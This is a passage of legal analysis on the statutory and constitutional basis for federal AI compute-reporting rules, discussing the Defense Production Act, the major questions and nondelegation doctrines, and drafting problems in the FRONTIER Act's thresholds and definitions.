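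The connection to defense production is weaker for some of the safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know whether developers had found that their models could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy themselves. It said the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract such dangers. A developer could reply that officials just wanted to find out which models were dangerous, and could quote the bureau's announcement, which called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds more like regulation than a study of industrial capacity.

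Some supporters wanted the bureau to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked for wider quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips. These may be good ideas, but each is further from an industrial survey than the bureau's rule, and section 705 does not make clear where the bureau would have to stop.

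A court might well have split the rule, upholding the questions about training runs and clusters but rejecting some of those about safety. Even Mehra thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the aim was to guard against foreign adversaries. But *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025), an article by a Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, notes that there is almost no case law on the Act.

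### The major questions doctrine

Mehra also suggests that the order might fall under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of broad words.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades, the agency had taken this to mean measures that make a plant run more cleanly. In 2015, it based limits on shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the EPA lacked the power to do this. The majority emphasized that the agency had found this power in a rarely used part of an old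 statute, that the power would let the agency decide how much of the country's electricity came from coal, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.

A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court struck down a plan to cancel student debt. The Secretary of Education had relied on a 2003 law that lets him "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency. The majority thought "modify" meant modest changes, and that a program estimated to cost $469 billion to $519 billion needed clearer authorization.

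Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and explained the doctrine as common sense about instructions. In her example, parents who give a babysitter a credit card and tell her to make sure the children have fun probably don't mean that she can take them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. Other justices treat the doctrine as a stricter rule that protects Congress's power to make law. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the Court has not settled which view is correct or what counts as vast significance.

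#### The tariff decision

The doctrine's latest major test was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026).

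The six justices disagreed about the reason. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that ordinary interpretation was enough, because a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine in parts of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. There he wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). He also refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, which weakens Mehra's suggestion a year earlier that courts would be less likely to apply the doctrine to a statute tied to the President's foreign-affairs powers.

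Only three justices applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs, and the doctrine now looks more tenuous, according to an article in *The Regulatory Review*. But the dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, all joined the majority in *West Virginia* and could apply the doctrine again to a rule about American companies. Kavanaugh might be harder for a challenger to win over if the rule rested on a defense law, because he wrote in a 2025 case that the doctrine does not suit national security or foreign policy.

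### Is a reporting duty a major question?

The 2024 proposal looks small beside the programs that the Court struck down.

| Program | Main statutory words | Power claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant limits (*West Virginia*) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shift electricity production away from coal | The national power supply |
| Debt cancellation (*Nebraska*) | "waive or modify" | Cancel student loans | $469 billion to $519 billion |
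| Emergency tariffs (*Learning Resources*) | "regulate" imports | Tax imports | More than $200 billion collected |
| Compute reports (2024 proposal) | "require such reports" | Collect quarterly reports | At most 15 companies and 5,000 hours a year |

If the people filling in the reports cost $500 an hour, the reports would cost $2.5 million a year. Ward infers from *Nebraska* that a program costing about $50 billion might trigger the major questions doctrine, although he warns that a fixed dollar line is an oversimplification. The annual cost of the reports would be one twenty-thousandth of that amount.

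Mehra argues that the true costs could be much higher, since compliance might delay new products. She also sees political significance in the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. AI has become more political since then, but courts consider the importance of the power an agency claims, not of the whole industry. A report of how many operations a company used does not settle any of the disputes in those bills.

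Novelty is a better argument for the challengers. Roberts noted in the tariff case that no earlier president had read the emergency law to allow tariffs. The bureau can cite a long history of industrial surveys, but it would have more trouble finding a precedent for permanent quarterly questions about the safety of a commercial product. A challenger could also argue from pending AI bills that Congress is still deciding whether to create such a program. If those bills fail, the argument will get stronger, as it did for the opponents of the EPA's plan.

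A duty to report compute is probably not a major question. The bureau would have been at greater risk from an ordinary reading of section 705, because a judge could have ruled against it just by deciding that some of its questions had too little to do with defense production. Three justices rejected the tariffs through an ordinary reading of the statute, without using the major questions doctrine.

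### If the agency can also halt training

By contrast, courts would almost certainly treat a power to stop a training run as a major question. The top tier of the July FRONTIER Act covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, and an order to stop could make much of that investment useless. The power would also let an official decide who may build the most advanced AI.

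Congress can still grant such a power if it does so clearly. In the tariff case, Roberts observed that when Congress had delegated its tariff powers in the past, it did so "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits" (quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments, *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA*). The limits also matter because the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an intelligible principle to follow.

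Whether a power to halt training puts the duty to report at legal risk depends on how Congress writes the two powers. The Defense Production Act keeps them fairly separate. The duty to report would rest on section 705, while another part of the Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies put defense orders first. Suppose an official learned of a large cluster from a report and ordered its owner to give the chips to a military project, which stopped a training run. The owner could argue that allocating a whole cluster was a major question and that the Act's broad words did not clearly authorize it. Even if the owner won, the duty to report could survive under section 705.

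A court would be more likely to strike down the reporting requirement if the power to require reports and the power to stop training runs came from the same vague phrase. If a statute let the Secretary "take measures necessary for the secure development of AI" and she used it to require reports, a judge would want to know what else counted as a measure. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2021 when it blocked a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, asking whether the health agency's interpretation would also let it order free grocery deliveries to the sick. A judge who realized that "measures" could include stopping a training run might read the word narrowly enough to exclude required reports as well.

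Congress could also connect the two powers through procedure. If a developer had to wait for the Secretary to accept its report before starting training, the report would in effect be a license application. The model grant of authority set out earlier avoids this by forbidding the Secretary to require approval for a training run. All three of the main AI proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, so anyone adding a compute reporting duty to one of them should put it in its own section, with its own grant of power.

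### What a new statute must say outright

Congress could settle most of the arguments about section 705 by enacting one sentence: "Each quarter, a developer shall report to the Secretary every AI training run above the threshold."

The words "AI training run" mean that the agency does not have to show that training a model is part of defense production. If Congress also wants the results of safety tests, it should name them just as plainly, because that part of the 2024 proposal was the most open to legal challenge.

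The word "shall" makes the report compulsory, but the statute also needs a penalty large enough to matter to large companies. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. The bill to renew the Act would raise the maximum to $100,000.

A law that requires reports "each quarter" avoids the objection that a study has to end. The model grant of authority lets the Secretary prescribe the "timing" of reports, but a developer could argue that this covers only the due date of a single report. The sentence that creates the duty should therefore say that reports recur and leave the exact dates to the Secretary. A developer could then no longer claim that Congress had never authorized the reports, though it could still argue that compulsory reports violate its freedom of speech.

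## How much guidance Congress must give the agency

A law that clearly delegates a decision to an agency can still violate the Constitution if it gives the agency no guidance on how to decide. Article I gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it to anyone else. Congress may leave an agency discretion in carrying out a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to follow. Challengers hardly ever win on this ground, but a developer suing over a compute reporting rule would probably raise it. The words Congress uses to meet the test also shape how a judge reads the agency's powers.

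### From a tariff to a sex-offender registry

The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States*, a 1928 Supreme Court case. A 1922 law told the President to raise or lower a tariff by up to half when the existing rate did not equalize production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the law because Congress had chosen the policy of equalizing costs and left the President to find the facts.

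In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. One let the President ban shipments of oil pumped beyond state quotas, but gave him no guidance on when to do so (*Panama Refining v. Ryan*). The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, usually drafted by trade groups, with almost no standard for what a code should contain (*Schechter Poultry v. United States*). These are the only two times the Court has struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, which calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

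The Court has since upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld a law telling the EPA to set air standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health. It also explained that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. The EPA needs substantial guidance to set air standards that affect the whole economy, but none to decide which grain elevators count as "country elevators". Choosing a method for counting training operations is closer to defining "country elevators" than to setting national air standards.

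The challengers' best recent chance was *Gundy v. United States* in 2019. A 2006 law requires sex offenders to register and makes it a crime not to. Congress let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of that duty to the perhaps half a million people convicted before the law passed. Four of the eight participating justices read the act as a whole to require him to register these earlier offenders as soon as feasible, and they thought that was easily enough guidance. Justice Alito gave them a fifth vote but offered to reconsider the Court's approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He would generally let agencies only fill in details or find the facts that bring a rule written by Congress into effect.

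*Gundy* is the closest of these cases to compute reporting because an official decided who had to report information to the government. Four justices had to infer the limits on that official's discretion from the statute, so a drafter can avoid most of the dispute by stating such limits explicitly.

### The universal-service case

Six years later, the challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to abandon the intelligible-principle test, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three.

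The case concerned a 1996 law that makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund for "universal service". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spends the money on phone and internet subsidies for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the commission divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and every carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the commission the power to tax with no limit on the amount.

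Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The majority found both mainly in the statute's description of the program. The commission must raise a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as a ceiling as well as a floor, because raising more than the program needs would be more than sufficient. The commission cannot freely expand the program to lift that ceiling, because the statute names the beneficiaries and allows a subsidy only for a service that most residential customers already subscribe to, that is affordable, and that is essential to education, public health or public safety.

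Two phrases in the law looked more open-ended. One describes universal service as an "evolving level" of services that the commission sets periodically. The majority said the commission may change which services it funds as technology advances, but each service must still meet the statutory conditions. The other phrase lets the commission adopt additional principles, but these must be "consistent with" the rest of the statute and so cannot override it. A compute statute can likewise let the agency update technical details while the statute itself defines their purpose.

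#### Why Congress did not need a number

Consumers' Research wanted a special rule for taxes requiring Congress to set a rate, a cap or something equivalent. The Court had already refused to create such a rule in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989, and the majority noted that many other laws let agencies raise money without a numerical limit. It also thought the rule would produce absurd results, because a law with strict limits in words would always fail while a law with a number would always pass, even if the number was too high to limit anything.

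A statute that let the Secretary of Commerce choose any reporting threshold between one operation and 10⁴⁰ would give her no guidance, despite its numerical limits. If it instead told her to cover the training runs most likely to produce models with dangerous abilities, it would probably survive review even without a number. Numerical limits are still useful to a drafter because they leave a judge less to interpret.

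The decision also helps defend the fee clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must charge large developers registration fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of running the registry. By the majority's reasoning, "sufficient" means the fees cannot exceed those expenses.

#### What the separate opinions signal

Gorsuch dissented again, joined by Thomas and Alito, and argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, was in the majority this time. A stricter test would have needed two more votes. A reporting duty raises no money, so the dissent's main objection would not apply to it, though it could apply to a fee.

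Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote in a concurrence that the end of *Chevron* and the growth of the major questions doctrine had already relieved much of the concern about broad delegations. He was more troubled by delegations to independent agencies, whose leaders the President cannot freely dismiss. A program run by the Secretary of Commerce avoids that problem. Justice Jackson's short concurrence dealt with delegations to private bodies.

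A cautious drafter can aim to satisfy the *Gundy* dissent as well as the majority. Congress would set the reporting duty and the starting threshold itself, and let the Secretary change the threshold only after finding specified facts. The 1922 tariff law worked similarly.

### The FRONTIER Act's threshold clause

Section 3(f) of the U.S. House's July version of the FRONTIER Act is an unusually detailed delegation. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the operation count that defines a frontier model and the revenue and spending figures that define the two tiers of larger developers. She must set each threshold at the level she "determines is best calculated to ensure" that the definitions cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the others. She must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of developing models, inflation,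 and the effect of a change on certain regulated companies. She must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish her decision and its basis. A new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after she publishes it and applies only to later obligations.

This delegation easily passes the intelligible-principle test. The policy is to match coverage to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Like "sufficient", the standard limits the Under Secretary in both directions, because she can err by covering too many developers or too few. She can change only a few named figures. The word "determines" makes clear that Congress wants her judgment, so a court would review her choice of number deferentially.

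An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, avoided this question. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, the draft would have let the Commerce Department's AI testing center only suggest updates to definitions such as "frontier model". An agency that only makes suggestions exercises no delegated power over the threshold, but Congress must then pass a new law for every change.

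#### A duty in two directions and a power in one

The clause is constitutional but badly drafted. It requires the Under Secretary to find the threshold that best captures dangerous models, but she can only raise the existing one.

Suppose that by 2028 better training methods let developers match a 10²⁶-operation model with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and that models of this kind present a catastrophic risk. The level "best calculated" to cover them is no higher than 3 × 10²⁵. If the Under Secretary adopted it, a newly covered developer would sue and almost certainly win, because the bill lets her only "increase" thresholds and the criteria only govern how she uses that power. If she left the number alone, a group that wanted wider coverage could sue on the ground that she "shall set each threshold" at the best level. That group would probably lose too, because a court would hesitate to order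 her to do what the statute does not allow.

A judge would most likely reconcile the two paragraphs by reading the duty as a limit on increases. The Under Secretary could raise a threshold only to the level that best fits the risk, and would otherwise have to leave it unchanged. But then one of the factors, advances in algorithms, could justify not raising the threshold, but never lowering it.

It is also unclear whether she may partly reverse an increase, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide. Suppose she raises the threshold to 10²⁷ and later wants to lower it to 5 × 10²⁶. The bill lets her increase the quantity "specified in" the definition. If that means the number Congress enacted, 5 × 10²⁶ is still an increase. If it means the number currently in force, 5 × 10²⁶ is a reduction, which she has no power to make. The biennial review covers only whether "an increase is warranted",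 which supports the second reading. But the APA counts repealing a rule as rulemaking, so she could argue that the power to adopt an increase includes the power to undo it.

The standard also fails to distinguish among the three tiers of developer. For each tier, the Under Secretary is supposed to include developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude those who do not, which, taken literally, would put the same companies in every tier. Congress presumably wants the top tier to cover companies that can afford a licensed verifier, or whose size makes them more dangerous, but the clause includes neither aim. The statute needs to state a separate purpose for each tier.

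Congress could fix the main conflict in two ways. It could replace "increase" with "adjust" and add limits in both directions. Or, if it wants the threshold only to rise, it could let the Under Secretary increase it "upon finding that models below the new threshold do not present catastrophic risk", a finding that fits a power only to raise the threshold. A power to lower the threshold needs more careful guidance because lowering it imposes duties on companies that Congress did not originally cover, whereas raising it only releases companies from duties.

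### What a list of factors does

Drafters often add a list of factors to show that the agency's discretion has limits, but a list also creates new grounds for a lawsuit. If Congress writes that the Secretary "shall consider" four things and she ignores one, a court can set the rule aside without deciding whether the threshold was sensible.

A court may also read a factor as a requirement. The universal-service law says the FCC "shall consider the extent to which" a service is essential and widely used. Consumers' Research argued that the commission could consider these points and then ignore them. To show that the statute imposed real limits, the majority read each criterion as a separate requirement. The government won, but the FCC can no longer fund a service that fails one of them. If a compute statute listed "the number of universities affected", the Secretary would want the text to make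 clear that this was a factor to weigh and that no particular number would decide the matter.

Congress should always say whether the agency should consider cost. One sentence in a compute statute would avoid the problems the EPA faced in two cases. In *Whitman*, the Court held that the EPA could not consider cost when setting air standards, because the provision did not allow it. The EPA later lost the 2015 power-plant case because it had ignored cost.

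The July version of the FRONTIER Act only partly addresses cost. The factor about regulated companies refers to "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6", but section 5 covers only the very large developers, and section 6 mainly confirms that the two larger tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them. The smallest covered developers' duties are in section 4, so a small company could have trouble arguing that the Under Secretary had to consider its costs. The reference may be a drafting error, because the same clause cites lettered definitions such as "subsection (l)" when the bill numbers them. Judges can correct an obvious error like the lettering, since the letters match the order of the definitions, but the reference to sections 5 and 6 is harder to correct because it makes sense as written.

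A delegation can be constitutional even if it lists factors that conflict. Courts usually let the agency decide how much weight to give each factor, but the agency must explain its choice in the record.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation much broader power. As quoted by Hashim and colleagues, it would let the center require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

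Those words identify what the center may control, but they don't specify what rate of growth is too fast or what facts would justify a limit. The FRONTIER clause, by contrast, identifies the danger and directs the Under Secretary to match coverage to it. Capability growth also has no settled unit of measurement, whereas compute can be counted in operations. The center would have to decide which abilities matter, how to measure them and how much growth to allow in a year.

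A court would read the words alongside the rest of the act. If another part tied the limits to a defined danger, that could supply the principle, as the purpose of the sex-offender law did in *Gundy*. The majority in *Consumers' Research* also looked for limits across the whole statute. But *Whitman* requires more guidance for greater powers, and controlling the pace of an industry is a far greater power than changing a reporting threshold. Even a general aim such as "safety" might satisfy the current majority, but the three dissenters would probably want much more. The major questions doctrine would separately require clear authorization.

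Congress could strengthen the provision by requiring the center to make a finding before it acts. For example, the law could allow a limit only if the center found that a developer's models were gaining dangerous abilities faster than evaluators could test for them. It could also require that the limit be no stricter than necessary to let testing catch up, and that it expire after a year. A judge would then know what the center was trying to achieve and when the limit had to end.

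### Private verifiers

The Constitution restricts what Congress or an agency may let private experts decide. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which private boards proposed rules and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

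A private nonprofit company runs the universal-service fund for the FCC and makes the initial projections of expenses and revenue used to calculate carriers' payments. The majority in *Consumers' Research* accepted this because the FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget, sets its rules and can revise its projections. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* says the commission relied on the company "only for non-binding advice". The commission's approval is automatic if it makes no change within 14 days, but this did not change the result.

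The lower court had reached the opposite result because it thought that Congress's broad delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the doctrine on delegation to agencies keeps them from legislating, while the doctrine on private delegation keeps private bodies from governing. A compute statute could therefore combine a broad grant to the Secretary with private auditors, provided each part was lawful. In her concurrence, Jackson doubted that there is a separate doctrine against private delegation.

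The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create an arrangement that resembles the one the Court approved. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safeguards. The organization would need the Under Secretary's approval for its methods, and she could revoke its license. If it thought a company's safeguards were inadequate, it could recommend changes. The company would have to respond in writing within 14 days but would not have to adopt the recommendations. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would refer the matter to the Secretary, who alone could issue an emergency order.

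Two other powers are more open to legal challenge. An organization can demand access to any records, staff or systems "reasonably necessary" for its work, and a developer that refuses faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The organization also chooses how often to report, within the Under Secretary's regulations and at least every six months, and the developer must respond to each report. This lets a private body impose legal duties on a company without a government decision in each case. A court would probably still uphold the system, because the regulations can limit both powers and only the government can seek the penalties. But Congress could reduce the risk by letting a developer ask the Under Secretary to review a disputed demand before penalties begin.

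Using auditors to check operation counts would raise little legal difficulty if the Secretary decided whether a report was wrong. Defining the count by "the current method published by" an industry standards group would be a serious mistake. If developers controlled the group, they could change the method to remove themselves from the law's coverage, or to add a competitor, without any decision by the Secretary. She should instead adopt a particular edition of the method by regulation and decide for herself whether to adopt the next one.

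### Criminal penalties

When violating an agency's rule is a crime, the agency helps determine who can go to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress must give an agency more guidance in such cases. Congress had let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The defendants, convicted over a drug banned this way, argued that an intelligible principle was not enough for a criminal law.

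The Court unanimously upheld the convictions without settling the question. It acknowledged that its earlier cases were unclear, but found that this law would pass even a stricter test. The law required the Attorney General to consider the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. The ban could last no more than 18 months. The Court added that a defendant could challenge the ban at his trial.

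The July version of the FRONTIER Act creates only one new crime, willfully violating an emergency order or causing someone else to do so, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Secretary can issue a final order only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the order lapses after 90 days unless she renews it on a new finding. That guidance compares well with the drug law's. The bill's weak point is that it bars courts from reexamining a final order's validity in an action under the enforcement subsection, which also contains the crime. If "action" includes a prosecution, a defendant could not use the defense that the Court relied on in *Touby*. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting that bar to civil cases.

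Under the bill, developers that failed to file reports would face only civil penalties. This approach would be sensible for a compute law too. If failing to report were a crime, every change in the threshold would change who was committing one. Congress could instead limit criminal liability to knowingly false reports, so that the statute itself would define the crime and the Secretary's definitions would matter much less.

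### A model clause on purpose and limits

The clause below lets the Secretary raise or lower thresholds and requires a finding that fits either change. It lists cost among the factors and tells her to decide how much weight each one gets. She may consider factors that are not listed, because a closed list would invite a lawsuit whenever her explanation mentioned anything else, but every factor must relate to the purpose in subsection (a). The multiples in subsection (d) are placeholders for limits Congress would choose. They apply to the threshold Congress enacted, so earlier adjustments do not change the limits.

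> **Model clause written for this reference: purpose, factors and outer limits**
>
> (a) PURPOSE.—The purpose of the reports required by this Act is to inform the Secretary who is using computing power on the scale needed to train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and where, so that the Government can identify models that may seriously endanger national security or public safety.
>
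> (b) ADJUSTMENT.—The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the threshold for a covered training run or a covered cluster upon finding that the new threshold would better serve the purpose in subsection (a).
>
> (c) FACTORS.—In making that finding, the Secretary shall consider, and decide what weight to give, each of the following:
>
> (1) changes in the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability;
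>
> (2) changes in the speed and cost of computing hardware;
>
> (3) the number and size of the persons who would have to report; and
>
> (4) the cost to those persons of reporting.
>
> (d) OUTER LIMITS.—The Secretary may not—
>
> (1) set a threshold below one-tenth of, or above 100 times, the number enacted in this Act;
>
> (2) adjust the same threshold more than once in any 12-month period; or
>
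> (3) apply a lower threshold to a training run that began before the lower threshold took effect.
>
> (e) PRIVATE BODIES.—The Secretary may obtain advice from a private body but shall make each decision under this section. A standard published by a private body has legal effect under this Act only if the Secretary adopts a specific edition of it by regulation.

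## Defining who must report and what they must report

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations does little to determine who must report until someone decides what counts as an operation, which operations belong to the same training run, and which company is responsible for the run. Congress would do better to write a core meaning into each definition and expressly leave the hard cases to the Secretary of Commerce than to delegate every question or try to answer them all itself. A company that trains a huge model in its own data center should be able to tell from the statute alone that it must report. Lawsuits over the reporting rule would then mostly concern the hard cases, where the Secretary could rely on an express delegation.

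The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act is a good test case because later bills may well borrow its definitions. Section 2 defines 22 terms, but not "operation" or "training run." The bill also does not define a computing cluster, because it places no duties on data centers.

### Operations

The July bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point. This definition is basically sound, but it allows large disagreements about the total.

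Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Engineers usually count this as two operations, although a modern chip does both in one instruction. The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token follows that convention. If a developer counted each multiply-and-add pair as one operation, a run of 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations would count as only 5.1 × 10²⁵, and the developer would not have to report.

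Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which can add about a third to the work. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the standard estimate could use almost 1.07 × 10²⁶ on the actual chips. Without a definition, a judge would have to choose between the two totals. She could settle the first dispute by looking at how engineers used the word when Congress passed the law, but that would help less with the second, since engineers use both totals for different purposes.

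Congress can settle the first problem in one sentence because the convention is unlikely to change. It should let the Secretary decide how to treat repeated calculations and operations on very low-precision numbers, which take less work, because hardware makers keep changing both.

### One training run or several

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and then 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model crosses the threshold only because the July bill counts later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized set of data) and reinforcement learning along with the initial training. A court could easily decide this case because Congress would have specified in the text which training counts.

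Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training.

The July wording still leaves a gap. Suppose that 1.5 × 10²⁵ of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning went into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the rest into adjusting its internal numbers. A developer could argue that only the adjustments count as training, reducing the total to 9.5 × 10²⁵. The bill's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably covers the attempts too, since the method cannot work without them, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming them.

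Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning under the 2023 order only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose that figure because they found that performance improved by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent. Their rule would count the reinforcement learning in the example above, which is 22 percent of the initial training. It would not count 1 × 10²⁵ operations added to an initial 9.5 × 10²⁵, although the July bill would. Simple addition is easier to defend because, under a 15 percent rule, a developer could keep each of several rounds of fine-tuning below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that estimates of how much compute these techniques save come from experiments designed for other purposes.

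Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its own compute count. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that this kind of reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so regulators might treat a student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations as if it had used 2 × 10²⁶. They also estimate that enlarging a trained model's network and continuing to train it saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute.

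Congress should not put these estimates in a statute, because they will change. It could let the Secretary count the teacher's operations when the same company trained both models. If the teacher belonged to someone else, the student's developer often could not know how much compute the teacher took.

### A company that modifies someone else's model

The July bill's definition of "frontier developer" covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using the threshold quantity of compute. The definition works well when one company does all the training, but many companies start with a model that another has published.

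Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using 10²¹ operations. A single H100 chip could do the fine-tuning in about a month. The modified model's total is still above 10²⁶, because the count includes "the original training run" and the bill does not require the same company to have conducted it. On that reading, the firm has trained a frontier model and must file the same transparency and incident reports as any other frontier developer, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

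The firm would answer that a developer must itself use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that it used only 10²¹. It could add that the bill counts modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests one developer working on its own earlier model. I expect many judges would prefer this reading, because the other would cover many small firms.

But the narrower reading has an odd result when the work is more evenly divided. If one company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and an unrelated company then used 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer.

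The bill's term "substantial modification" does not resolve the problem. The threshold includes computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", which a summary from Rep. Trahan's office shortens to "any subsequent substantial modification". That suggests minor fine-tuning does not count. But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which requires no training. The definition is also circular, because only a frontier model can have a substantial modification, yet a developer must count the computing used for such modifications to find out whether it has a frontier model.

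The Under Secretary must issue criteria defining a substantial modification, so she might try to fix this by regulation. A developer could argue that Congress gave her power over changes in deployment, not over the compute count.

Other bills define developers differently. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill that has since lapsed, included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, however little. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from this June, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would exempt most small firms that modify models, but it would also exempt a new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and not yet sold anything.

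California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a more useful approach. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A compute statute could likewise set a minimum for the modifying company's own work. Congress should choose that minimum itself, because it determines whether the law applies to a handful of companies or thousands.

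### A run that has started but not finished

The July bill treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the weights were stolen before training passed that threshold, the developer could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model and need not report the theft. For example, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100 chips at the usual efficiency would take about 181 days. If thieves copied the weights on day 72, the run would have used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

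The government would point to the words "initiated the training of". Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the obvious purpose of these words is to cover developers before they finish training. But the developer could reply that the words still have some effect if they cover only a run that has passed 10²⁶ operations and is still going. Even if the developer counts as a frontier developer on day 72, the duty to report the theft also depends on whether the stolen weights belong to a frontier model.

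California's 2025 frontier AI law, reprinted by Counsel Stack, deals with the first of these problems. Its definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and a New York State Senate bill uses the same words. The July FRONTIER Act's definition closely resembles California's but omits those words, as does a bill from the Illinois General Assembly. A developer's lawyer would argue that Congress knew of the California wording and chose not to adopt it.

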